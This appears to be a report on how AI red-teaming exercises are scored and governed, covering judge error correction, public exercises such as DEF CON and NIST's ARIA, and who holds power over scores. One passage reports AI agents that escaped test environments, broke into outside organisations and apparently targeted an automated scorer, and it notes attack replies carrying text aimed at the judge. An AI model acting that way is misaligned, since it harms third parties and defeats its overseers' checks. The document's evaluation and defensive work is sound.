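The assessors' own errors also affect the total. A single assessor who wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes, as in the earlier example, would record about six false successes in the unflagged sample. Most of the eight successes could then be mistakes, and each mistake would add four to the total. It is therefore worth reading every log in this sample a second time.

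### Why assessors must check unflagged attempts

If the bank had checked only the flagged attempts, it would have estimated 91.8 successes, or 9.2%. It would have missed about a quarter of the successes and had no way of knowing. The judge's high overall accuracy, about 88%, would not have revealed the problem either.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on replies from four models under five kinds of attack. People labelled 6,642 replies, but only ones that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful. They confirmed 1,437 of these (22%) as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges did little better than chance. They would probably do better on a full set of logs, because the selection removed most plain refusals, which are easy to score.

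In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, correcting for replies wrongly flagged as harmful changed the ranking of attacks on one model. Best-of-N, which tries many variations of a request and keeps the most harmful reply, went from the highest success rate to the lowest. Repeated tries give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly counts 1% of failed tries as successes, 100 independent failed tries have a 63% chance of at least one false success. But the correction can only lower success rates, because nobody looked for successes that the first judge missed.

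In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, people used records of what the agent did to check equal numbers of attempts that a judge had scored as successes and as failures. They found some false successes but no missed ones, and the study cautions that this does not prove that the judge never misses any. At the bank, even if assessors found no successes among the 200 unflagged attempts, there could still be about 12 among all 820.

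Other judges miss many successes. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 successes and wrongly counted only six failures as successes. The bank therefore cannot assume that automated success rates are always too high or always too low.

A two-stage check is also likely to overlook a single critical success that the judge misses, because assessors read only 24% of the unflagged attempts. To find such cases, the bank needs targeted searches, such as one for any reply containing the address of a customer in physical danger.

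### Comparing two versions of the agent

After repairing the agent, the bank may want to save time by assuming that the judge makes the same errors as before. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct a judge's result using its error rates:

True rate = (flagged share − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *t* is the share of successes the judge flags, and *f* is the share of failures it wrongly flags as successes. In the two-stage example, *t* is about 74% and *f* about 10%. Suppose the judge flags 12% of attempts on the repaired agent. With the old error rates, the corrected success rate is about 3%, so the repair appears to have prevented three quarters of the successes.

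But the repair may also have changed how the agent writes. Suppose the old agent often repeated the attacker's account number while refusing, which led the judge to count some refusals as successful attacks, and the new agent doesn't. If *f* has dropped to 3%, the true success rate is (0.12 − 0.03) / (0.74 − 0.03), or 12.7%, and the repair achieved nothing.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of failure in real data. Two judges scored answers that two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to exam questions. Fiedler measured each judge's quality as *J* = *t* − *f*, where *t* is the share of correct answers the judge marked correct and *f* is the share of incorrect answers it marked correct. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than guessing. In biology, one judge had a *J* of 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. Using the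 same error rates for both models led to high confidence that the worse model was better.

The study concerns exam answers, but the accuracy of automated judges also varies by target model when they score attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of one model's replies to direct harmful requests and 58% of another's. Timm and colleagues list their judge's error rates separately for each model and type of risk.

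Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, with confidence intervals. The correction divides by *J*, so a low *J* magnifies any error in *t* or *f*. The interval for the corrected rate has to include uncertainty from both the judged attempts and the human-labelled sample.

The safest approach for the bank is to repeat the two-stage check on the repaired agent. With 300 checks per round and rates near 12.5%, the difference between the rounds would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is enough to confirm a fall to 5% but not to 10%.

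### When the judge shares the target's weaknesses

A judge based on the same language model as the target may fall for the same tricks. Suppose an attacker pretends to be a branch manager and convinces the agent that a refund is authorised. The judge may also accept the claim and score the refund as legitimate. Checking the ledger entry and the written refund policy would expose the mistake.

A judge from another company may help, but it can have the same weaknesses. In Fiedler's biology test, one judge was a newer Gemma model and the other came from Mistral. Both were much worse at scoring Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's, so a shared model family cannot be the whole explanation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some requests on which four judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. If the bank uses several judges, assessors should still check attempts on which the judges all agree.

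The judge can become a target. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automated scorer worked. The bank should keep the judge's prompt and verdicts where neither the agent nor the red team can reach them. Replies may also contain text meant for the judge, such as a claim that exercise control has already ruled the attempt a failure. Assessors should read any log that mentions scoring.

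The investigation also shows how unreliable AI can be at analysing logs. The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents overlooked a large amount of data and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". METR nevertheless thought the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI.

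The analysis agents used one of the models involved in the attack. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose log they were reading and could make deceptive behaviour sound more innocent than it was. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out.

Their reports were also so long and difficult that people struggled to check them. The bank can reduce this problem by requiring the judge to cite the decisive ledger entry or customer record for each success. An assessor can check a ledger entry in seconds, but verifying a two-page explanation may take longer than reading the log.

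## How public AI red-teaming exercises scored their results

The bank exercise is invented, but organisers have run real ones in public, the largest with more than 2,000 attackers. Five of them took place in 2023 and 2024. Two were at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, one was part of NIST's ARIA programme, one accompanied a cybersecurity conference and one was in Singapore. Humane Intelligence helped organise all but the second DEF CON exercise, so they are not independent attempts to solve the same problem.

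### Seven judges at DEF CON 31

At DEF CON 31 in 2023, 2,244 people tried to break language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt tasks from a board of 21. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, citing a New York Times report, says seven judges scored their submissions.

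The contestants produced over 17,000 conversations, or about 2,400 per judge. They presumably submitted far fewer for judging, but at the six minutes per log assumed for the bank, even a tenth would have given each judge 24 hours of reading in two and a half days.

The conversations were also hard to judge. According to the summary of the organisers' report, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful strategies resembled ordinary use. For example, contestants asked for a story, or claimed authority on a subject until the model agreed with something false. If someone requests a story about a politician's secret crimes, a judge has to decide whether the result is fiction or disinformation.

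The targets also differed, because some developers supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. The organisers say this made their analysis harder, as did the lack of data on which developer's model had written each reply. Hiding the developer's name can protect judges from bias, but analysts need it afterwards. Contestants also chose their own tasks, so a task's success rate would partly reflect who picked it. ITPro Today notes that the report does not claim to settle how common such failures are.

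The report's five authors included representatives of Cohere and Google, whose models were among the targets, and all the event's partners could review the text before publication. The authors state that they worked independently. The organisers put the conversations on GitHub as a "semi-public" dataset, so outsiders can check at least part of the work.

### The developer as judge at DEF CON 32

The following year's exercise had a single target, the open model OLMo. CSET (2024) calls it "less flashy and more procedural", because participants had to write reports on flaws instead of hunting for one-off prompts. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants filed 200 reports in two days. Each report had to show that OLMo behaved in a way that conflicted with its documentation. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

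The judges came from the Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo, and from its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, so the developer was helping to score attacks on its own model. The organisers chose this arrangement to rehearse how a company would handle reports from the public, since in computer security the vendor usually runs programmes for handling such reports. Most of the paper's authors work for these two organisations, so its account of what went wrong comes largely from the judges' side.

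The panel judged whether each reported flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether the flaw contradicted the documentation. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. To save time, the panel fully reviewed only reports that passed quicker checks. It sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure.

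A single example is weak evidence about a system that sometimes fails by chance. Suppose the documentation claims that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests. If the claim is true, an attacker who sends 60 should still expect about three to get through, but 12 getting through would be strong evidence against it. The software logged every prompt and reply, so attackers could not hide the requests that the filter had stopped. When the panel spot-checked the logs, it found several reports whose arguments did not match the data.

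The panel changed its criteria during the event. At first it rejected single-prompt attacks, but during the first day it introduced a $50 bounty for interesting ones, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Participants then submitted so many jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) that the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of that day. McGregor and colleagues defend the $50 bounty as a way to keep people motivated. They describe a security engineer who was frustrated by the early rejections and the later change, but kept talking to the panel and eventually won $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

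His case also shows a risk of this approach, since someone with an equally good finding who left after the first rejection would have earned nothing. Participants could revise a rejected report with the panel's advice, and volunteers called ombudspeople helped them make their case. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* shows the organisers as an appeal body above the panel, but McGregor and colleagues mention no appeals.

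While judging the reports, the panel discovered that it had misunderstood how the target worked. A separate program, WildGuard, was supposed to block harmful requests. At the event, it instead sent them back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow. This made jailbreaks easier, so some reports described the event's configuration more than the model's usual safeguards. The participants did not know about this setup either.

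Other decisions depended on facts outside the logs. A reply could be harmful or harmless depending on why the user wanted it, and some content that is ordinary in one country is illegal in another. The panel could consult lawyers and other specialists, but McGregor and colleagues think it coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and submitted similar reports. They advise companies that cannot judge reports about a particular use, such as medical advice, to consider prohibiting that use.

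### Outside annotators in the ARIA pilot

In NIST's ARIA pilot in autumn 2024, trained annotators scored the results separately from the testers, which was closer to the bank's model. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues state that five organisations submitted seven applications. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled as attackers through a public qualifier.

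In one scenario, attackers tried to make a TV guide reveal plot twists, which stood in for private data. An application violated its "guardrail" if it revealed a spoiler or withheld harmless information. A system that refused every question would therefore fail, although the bank's rule would count no successful attacks against it. Annotators also didn't have to judge the asker's motive, which had troubled the DEF CON panel, because a plot twist is a spoiler no matter who asks for it. An application that protects plot twists may not protect bank records, and NIST intended to test how well the scenarios represent real risks.

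*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan for annotation. Annotators study the scenarios, the questions and sample answers, then must pass a test. *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* (Amironesei) describes a workshop exercise to gather views on what makes a good example. Several annotators read each dialogue without being told whether it came from an attacker, an ordinary user or a script, although Schwartz and colleagues admit that an obvious attack reveals its source. Annotators are not allowed to guess at anyone's intentions. They discuss difficult cases regularly and try to settle disagreements by consensus. If they cannot agree, all their answers stay in the record and there is no majority vote. Senior annotators check a sample.

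According to NIST's pilot report, seven annotators produced 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. Four of them worked on the guardrail questions and made 964 annotations, or about 1.9 per dialogue. They recorded a violation 185 times and no violation 445 times, and answered "unable to determine" 111 times. In the other 223 cases, an annotator's answer to an earlier question meant that the violation question did not apply or could not be answered. Violations made up 29% of the yes-or-no answers but 19% of all 964 annotations.

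NIST also lists 267 "calibrated" decisions, of which 49 (18%) found a violation. The rate may have dropped from 29% because discussion removed false alarms or because the calibrated decisions cover different dialogues, but the totals alone don't show which.

### From annotations to the robustness score

ARIA's contextual robustness index combines the annotators' answers with questionnaires that the human testers filled in. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the calculation, which uses no automated judges:

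1. Convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk.
2. Average the answers to each question.
3. Average the questions, separately for annotators and testers.
4. Average those two results for each kind of testing.
5. Take the highest result among the three kinds of testing.

The three kinds are scripted prompts, red teaming and field testing, in which ordinary users try the application. Scripted prompts have no tester questionnaire, and field testing uses medians for some of the averages. NIST's pilot report gives three examples:

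| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, attackers' questionnaire | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming, average | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The attackers' opinion of their own work strongly influences these scores. Only two items from their questionnaire count, and one of them, their report of how many of their attacks succeeded, makes up a quarter of the red-teaming score. For the travel planner, the annotators' verdict on guardrail violations is one of eight annotation questions and makes up only a sixteenth of that score. If every attacker had claimed the maximum, the travel planner's overall score would have risen from 2.88 to about 4.9 without any change in the annotators' verdicts.

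The pilot score was meant to measure validity and reliability in general, not attack success rate, so NIST did not have to give the guardrail question most of the weight. But NIST decided which questions to count after the testing. In future, it intends to align the questions with the score during the design stage, and it plans to explore giving some questions more weight than others. NIST's *ARIA* slides list weighted averages as one possible way to combine the answers.

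Under the plan, annotators rate content quality and conversational flow only after finding a violation. If the pilot followed this plan, the averages for those ratings cover only dialogues with violations. Excluding those ratings would lower the travel planner's overall score to 2.64. One of the rating questions, about superfluous information, did not distinguish the applications, because all three scored 4.69 on it in red teaming.

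Taking the highest result stops a good score in one kind of testing from hiding a bad one in another, but it can also make the overall score depend on the weakest evidence. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from the scripted prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues caution that it is based on small samples. The red-teaming result could have been zero without changing the overall score. The highest of several uncertain scores also tends to be too high. If the true risk is 3 in all three kinds of testing and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1, the highest will average about 3.8.

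Greenberg and colleagues use the scores to describe the applications but do not rank them, because the pilot had no measure of uncertainty and the three applications did different tasks. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of this kind of evaluation.

### CAMLIS and Singapore

According to Kennedy and colleagues, Humane Intelligence and an undisclosed US government partner chose the attackers for the next exercise from the ARIA pilot's 30 highest scorers. On 24–26 October 2024, during the CAMLIS conference on machine learning in security, two teams attacked office software and other AI tools from four owners. They tried to make the tools produce harmful outputs in six categories from a NIST list of risks, and then assessed how useful the list was for red teaming.

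Kennedy and colleagues do not say who scored these attacks. Even with careful scoring, success rates from CAMLIS and the pilot would not be comparable, because the organisers had selected attackers for CAMLIS who had done well in the pilot. Scoring errors in the pilot could also have let in attackers whose failures had been counted as successes.

Singapore's challenge ran from 3 to 5 November 2024. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) names Humane Intelligence and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, as organisers. They wanted to correct a Western bias in red teaming by looking for content harmful in particular cultures. The challenge covered nine countries and languages, and Kennedy and colleagues say it produced data for new tests. Their short account does not describe the scorers for this challenge either.

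The choice of scorers probably matters most when these exercises test for cultural bias. Weidinger and colleagues found that members of a targeted group reported hate speech more often than outsiders did. If local minorities scored the replies in one country and members of the majority scored them in another, the success rates could differ even if the model behaved equally badly in both. To detect this, organisers would need at least two scorers with different backgrounds for each language and would have to publish their scores separately.

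### The five exercises compared

A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed detail, which the organisers may still have recorded or published. "Planned" marks a detail taken from the design document, which the pilot may not have followed.

| Exercise | Scorers | Blinding | Double-scoring | Agreement statistic | Appeal route | Published data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 31 | Seven judges | – | – | – | – | Conversations ("semi-public") |
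| DEF CON 32 | OLMo's developer and its safety partner | None described; judges met participants | Staged review, no independent second score described | None reported | Exercise organisers | Documentation changes, standard replies to participants |
| ARIA pilot | Seven trained annotators | Kind of testing withheld (planned) | About 1.9 guardrail annotations per dialogue | – | –; consensus review of disagreements planned | Annotation totals, example scores |
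| CAMLIS 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Singapore | – | – | – | – | – | – |

It was often unclear what the attackers were testing. DEF CON 31 mixed bare models with protected products, and the panel at DEF CON 32 learned about WildGuard's unusual setting only while reading reports. In both cases, a successful attack could reflect the configuration as much as the model. The bank can avoid this by giving assessors a description of every component before the first attempt and checking a few known attacks against that description.

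Organisers also made important scoring decisions late. The DEF CON 32 panel changed which attacks earned bounties, and participants lost payments they had reason to expect. After testing, NIST chose which questions would count towards its ARIA scores. Readers can work out the effect of dropping one of those questions, but to work out the effect of adding an omitted one, they would need NIST to publish the results for that question too. Neither decision shows bad faith, since both exercises were trying out new methods.

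### Which design choices deserve credit

The comparison cannot show that ARIA's trained annotators judged more accurately than the DEF CON panels. The targets, attackers and rules all differed, and none of the results described here includes a test of the scorers against reference labels. The rejection rate at DEF CON 32 may have been high because the developer's staff were too strict with criticism of their own model, because participants lacked experience with this kind of evidence, or because the rule was demanding.

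Some scoring choices proved useful within a single exercise, so the evidence for them does not depend on comparing exercises. At DEF CON 32, complete logs contradicted some claims that a panel with only screenshots might have accepted. In ARIA, the "unable to determine" option was used for 111 doubtful cases where a yes-or-no form would have forced a guess.

The evidence that the two-tier bounty and the face-to-face advice helped at DEF CON 32 is weaker. McGregor and colleagues saw reports improve, but the participants were also gaining experience, and the best-documented example comes from one unusually persistent engineer.

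To find out whether the developer's involvement changed the results, organisers could give the 200 reports, in their original wording, to an outside panel that does not know the first verdicts. If the outside panel accepted 60 reports and the developer's panel had accepted 40, the developer's panel would have been stricter. Organisers would still need a set of reports with agreed reference labels to find out which panel was right.

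## Authority over scores, stopping and follow-up

If nobody writes down who else should decide what counts, organisers can change it late in an exercise, as they did at DEF CON 32 and in the ARIA pilot. The bank's four assessors could score 1,000 logs carefully and still have no influence if a manager withheld the ledger, discarded awkward attempts or ignored the report.

### Seven powers

| Power | Case for the assessors | Case for exercise control or the owner | Suggested holder at the bank |
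|---|---|---|---|
| Demand evidence | A missing ledger entry can hide a success | Logs may reveal trade secrets | Assessors, with written reasons for any redaction |
| Void an attempt | Exercise control may want to hide its own faults | Exercise control knows when a system failed | Assessors, using facts from exercise control |
| Fix the score | Everyone else gains from a particular answer | Engineers know what a log entry means | Assessors, or the adjudicator in a dispute |
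| Set severity | A lower rating can save the launch date | The bank knows what an incident costs | Assessors |
| Halt the exercise | Staff may hesitate to spoil their own event | They are on the spot and can cut the connection | Exercise control, though anyone may demand a pause |
| Require a retest | Engineers may test their own repair too gently | Every retest costs time and money | Assessors, up to an agreed number of attempts |
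| Escalate | A manager may sit on bad news | Constant complaints would swamp the board | Any assessor, for listed reasons |

If assessors have a right to evidence, refusing it needs to have a consequence. Suppose the bank won't hand over some tool calls because they reveal how its fraud filter works. The assessors can mark the nine affected attempts as unresolved, and the report can give the success rate as a range from 5% (45 of 900) to 6% (54 of 900). This gives the bank a reason to produce the evidence if it dislikes the higher figure.

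The power to void attempts can change the result nearly as much as the power to score them. If exercise control voided nine of the 45 successes because the attackers "weren't using the agent normally", the success rate would fall to 4% without anyone changing a score. Exercise control still has to report faults such as a ledger outage, but the assessors decide which attempts the fault affected, and an address that leaked during the outage still counts.

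The bank should keep severity ratings separate from the order of repairs. If an attack exposes full payment histories through a feature that the bank will remove next week, the assessors still rate it as serious and it counts towards the limit of five, but the engineers can repair something else first.

Halting an exercise too late can hurt real people, while halting it by mistake loses little testing time. If the red team spreads its 1,000 attempts over 16 hours, a half-hour false alarm loses about 31 attempts. It therefore makes sense to let many people stop the exercise but few restart it. The bank's assessors score later and elsewhere, so the observer who sits with exercise control and records faults is the outsider best placed to demand a pause.

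According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. The bank could likewise require a retest of every serious or critical attack that succeeded. Each retest needs enough tries that an ineffective repair is unlikely to pass by chance. If an attack worked 20% of the time and the repair did nothing, ten new tries would all fail about 11% of the time, but 20 would all fail only about 1% of the time. Retesting six weaknesses with 20 tries each would add 24 hours of reading if two assessors scored every try.

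Assessors need a way to escalate problems without going through the people with the most to lose. For example, an assessor who finds a real customer's details in a log should be able to write to the board's risk committee the same day, without asking the product manager first.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002, a US war game, shows what can happen when the staff who run an exercise also control its results. It lasted three weeks, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some in the field and others in computer simulations. Joint Forces Command organised it to test new ideas about fast, high-technology warfare. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, led a "red" force against a "blue" force that represented the United States. The control staff, called the white cell, managed the game, judged the effects of each side's actions and could intervene.

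*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes how Van Riper struck first with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. Within about ten minutes he had sunk 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier. General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told the white cell to refloat them.

Van Riper set out his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report that the Pentagon later released in part. The release took eleven years and required reviews by five agencies, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

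In Van Riper's account, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare judged which ships the attack had destroyed. It then emerged that a fault in the simulation had stopped blue's defences from shooting down air-launched missiles. The officer removed every hit by those missiles and found that one fewer ship would have sunk. Exercise control put the losses at only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. It based that number on the "minimal ships needed" for blue to continue, rather than on evidence about the attack.

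Exercise control later refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons, had red troops surrender on two of four disputed islands and adjusted red's positions in the simulation to fit the planned landings. From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Zenko adds that red had to leave air defences in the open, where blue could easily destroy them, and could not fire on blue's transport aircraft. Van Riper gave up his command six days into the game. He concluded that the organisers had fixed the result by 31 July.

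Kernan and Major General Dean Cash defended the exercise at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan called it an experiment with new concepts rather than a contest. Real troops were waiting to practise a landing, and their transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real force would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the exercise lacked the time and land to do so.

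Kernan also thought the simulation had exposed the fleet unfairly. The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation put their virtual counterparts there too, much closer to red than the navy would normally go. His staff had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which kept attacking civilian traffic. Cash said the command had still learned something, because blue's staff had failed to anticipate a strike that their commander expected.

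These are good reasons for refloating the ships, but they don't justify changing the number that sank. Exercise control could have recorded the naval officer's count, reset the simulation and treated the rest of the game as a separate trial. It could also have argued that the faults made the attack invalid. The officer corrected for the missiles that blue's defences couldn't stop, but Van Riper mentions no correction for the ships' position in his report, so the losses in a normal formation remain unknown.

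Joint Forces Command later conceded part of the critics' case in its final report, which Zenko quotes as saying that the staff had constrained the red force "to the point where the end state was scripted". This is hard to reconcile with Kernan's statement at the briefing that nobody had decided the outcome in advance. Zenko warns that most accounts rely on Van Riper, who distrusted the new concepts before the game began.

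The U.S. Naval Institute (2002) describes a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in which umpires cancelled the sinking of several carriers to avoid offending senior officers.

In his report, Van Riper estimated how much most of the interventions and flaws he described would affect the assessment. He thought the game's one-sided news coverage would matter little, but he rejected any conclusion from blue's success against ballistic missiles because blue had fired 67 more interceptors than it could have owned. To do the same at the bank, exercise control can log every reset and rule change, and the assessors can note which scores each one affects.

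### What findings lead to in nuclear-plant drills

Someone still has to act on the final scores. In US drills for accidents at nuclear power plants, evaluators sort failures by what they imply for public safety. Under definitions published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a Level 1 finding is a failure that could lead to a determination that emergency preparedness outside the plant is inadequate, and a Level 2 finding is one that would not, by itself, harm public health and safety. Evaluators can also record "plan issues" and strengths.

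These findings mainly concern governments, not the companies that operate the plants. FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program Manual* (2023) describes oversight of the state, local, tribal and territorial governments around the plants. If a county fails to warn its residents during a drill, the finding is about the county's preparedness.

The wording also limits the evaluator's power. A Level 1 finding "could cause" a determination of inadequacy but does not guarantee one. The words "by itself" in the definition of Level 2 allow for several smaller failures that could add up to a dangerous one. The bank's limit of five serious successes also accounts for this possibility.

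The bank should attach a duty to each level of its severity scale before the exercise:

| Level | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Critical | Block the release, tell the risk committee the same day, repair and retest |
| Serious | Repair and retest, and block the release if there are five |
| Moderate | Repair within 30 days or explain in writing why not |
| Minor | Record the weakness and check whether an attacker could repeat it |

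### How European bank tests divide power

Tests of banks in the European Union already divide authority among several parties. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which attackers imitate the methods of real criminals or hostile states on the company's live systems. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains how to run one. Testers carry out the attacks. A small control team inside the company manages the test and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the systems. A test manager from a public authority makes sure the company follows the framework.

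| Power | Holder in a TIBER-EU test |
|---|---|
| Choose the targets | Control team, subject to the authority's approval |
| Demand evidence | Test manager, from the control team |
| Void results | Test manager, but only for the test as a whole |
| Judge results | Testers report weaknesses, and nobody gives a pass or fail |
| Halt the test | Control team |
| Plan repairs | The tested company |
| Escalate | Head of the control team and test manager, each to their own superiors |

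The control team can halt the test because it knows the systems and because the company is responsible for any damage. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) gives the example of defenders who mistake the test for a real attack and shut down critical servers or go to the police. The head of the control team should then pause the test. This person needs direct access to senior management and a mandate to take full control of the testing process.

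A company could abuse this power by stopping an attack that is about to succeed. To counter this, the test manager can invalidate the test, for instance for foul play. The company then receives no attestation, the document that lets authorities in other countries recognise the test. The manager has to warn the company as soon as there is a risk of invalidation. The company is still allowed to finish an invalid test for its own benefit.

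This arrangement protects the conduct of the test better than it protects the findings. The testers write the report on their own attacks, and no independent assessor scores them. The control team limits the room for argument by naming at least one "flag", an objective the testers must try to reach, for each system. But a flag that two people can interpret differently would raise the same problems as the bank's card digits.

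The test manager's position is still a useful model for the bank's assessors. The manager isn't responsible for running the test or for its outcome, and so has less to lose by making an unwelcome decision. The ECB also encourages authorities to keep the test managers' team separate from the officials who supervise the company. A company that expects its supervisor to punish every weakness has a reason to choose easy targets.

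### AI agents that reached real systems in 2026

The power to halt a test only helps if someone notices that something has gone wrong. The ECB expects the head of the control team to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the attacks, and so to rely on others to raise the alarm. Human testers can phone if they break something, but AI agents can keep working through the night without telling anyone.

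According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage in Fortune, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agents at any time, but for a week after the attack it didn't know that they had caused it.

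Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July 2026. Tom's Guide reports that Claude models reached the internet from test environments that should have been offline, and then entered the systems of outside organisations. That month, Anadolu Agency put the number of organisations at three and reported that the faulty tests went back to April.

METR investigated both cases afterwards. Tom's Guide mentions no outsider who was watching the tests or could have stopped them. An outside evaluator would also have missed the attacks if they could see the agents' test scores but not their outgoing connections.

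An automatic stop is probably more useful than an attentive assessor when an agent reaches outside the test environment. The test software can cut the connection as soon as the agent contacts an outside address, and a person can then decide whether to resume. Someone should be on call whenever an agent is running. The organiser also needs a phone number where outside organisations can report an intrusion, since the victim may notice it first.

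OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure was more than 100 times lower with the setup it uses for ChatGPT. This matters for customers' risk, but it doesn't make the original test any safer for outsiders. Because such an estimate comes from the system's owner, assessors should confirm it with a retest before they lower a severity rating.

### What the law and voluntary promises add

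DORA gives public authorities power over how a company conducts its test. The ECB (2025) explains in a guide for banks that DORA and its technical standards set binding requirements for what a test must achieve, while TIBER-EU offers non-binding guidance on how to meet them. The standards, published by the European Union (2025), let companies use TIBER-EU as far as it is consistent with the law. After a mandatory test, the company's supervisors may have to be given a summary, the repair plan and the attestation.

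None of this makes the verdict on a single attack legally binding. The attestation confirms that the company ran the test properly, so it can earn one even if the attackers reached every flag. The bank's exercise would not count as a DORA test anyway, because it uses a copy of the agent instead of live systems.

In late September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed the White House Accord, which commits them to using independent external auditors. Tom's Guide points out that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate. If an auditor concludes that a model is unsafe, the Accord does not legally oblige the company to act.

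The Frontier Model Forum also leaves the decisions with developers, who choose when to involve outside assessors and how deeply. It says outside assessments complement internal safety processes but don't replace them. This flexibility helps while qualified outsiders are scarce, but it also lets a developer bring in assessors too late to affect the release.

### A grant of authority for the bank

The bank therefore has to create any binding effect itself, through its contract with the assessors and a decision by its board. It should leave the release decision with the board, which answers for the consequences, but prevent anyone from changing a score to suit that decision. The risk committee could adopt the following text before the first attempt:

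The assessors may inspect every item in the evidence record. If the bank or exercise control withholds an item the assessors need, the assessors mark the attempt as unresolved and report the refusal. Under the frozen scoring rule, the assessors alone decide whether an attempt is valid, whether it succeeded and how severe it was. An adjudicator settles disagreements and appeals. Exercise control must halt the exercise at once if an attack reaches a real customer or system. Any participant or observer may demand a pause, and exercise control may resume only with the observer's written agreement. Exercise control may reset accounts or change conditions to keep the exercise going, but it must log each intervention and may not alter a score. The bank may not declare a serious or critical weakness repaired until the assessors have scored 20 new attempts to exploit it. If the scores exceed the agreed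 limits, only the risk committee may approve the release, and it must publish its reasons beside the unchanged scores. An assessor may write directly to the committee about withheld evidence, interference, harm to real people or a missed repair, and the committee must reply within two working days.

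## Assessors inside AI companies: access and the right to publish

The bank's assessors have a contractual right to inspect every item in the evidence record. Outside assessors who work inside AI companies have to negotiate their access, which varies a lot. Since October 2026, METR has had nearly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessors, while OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower.

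These embedded evaluators judge a company's safety practices broadly, including whether training rewards a model for deceiving its developers and whether monitoring software detects misbehavior. Scoring individual attacks is at most a small part of this work. But similar terms on access and publication would determine what evidence an assessor could use in a red-teaming exercise at one of these companies, and how much of the result outsiders could check.

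### Why the finished model is not enough

Suppose an AI company runs a red-teaming exercise on its own model, and a trick works in 5 of 20 tries. The transcripts may be enough to score those tries, but not to answer the questions that follow:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the weakness appear late in training? | Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training |
| Did the model misread a rule or knowingly break it? | Its written reasoning, which users may not see |
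| Did another attack fail only because the model had trained on it? | Training data |
| Did someone switch off a filter that afternoon? | System logs and the staff on duty |

When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it used non-public evidence from internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

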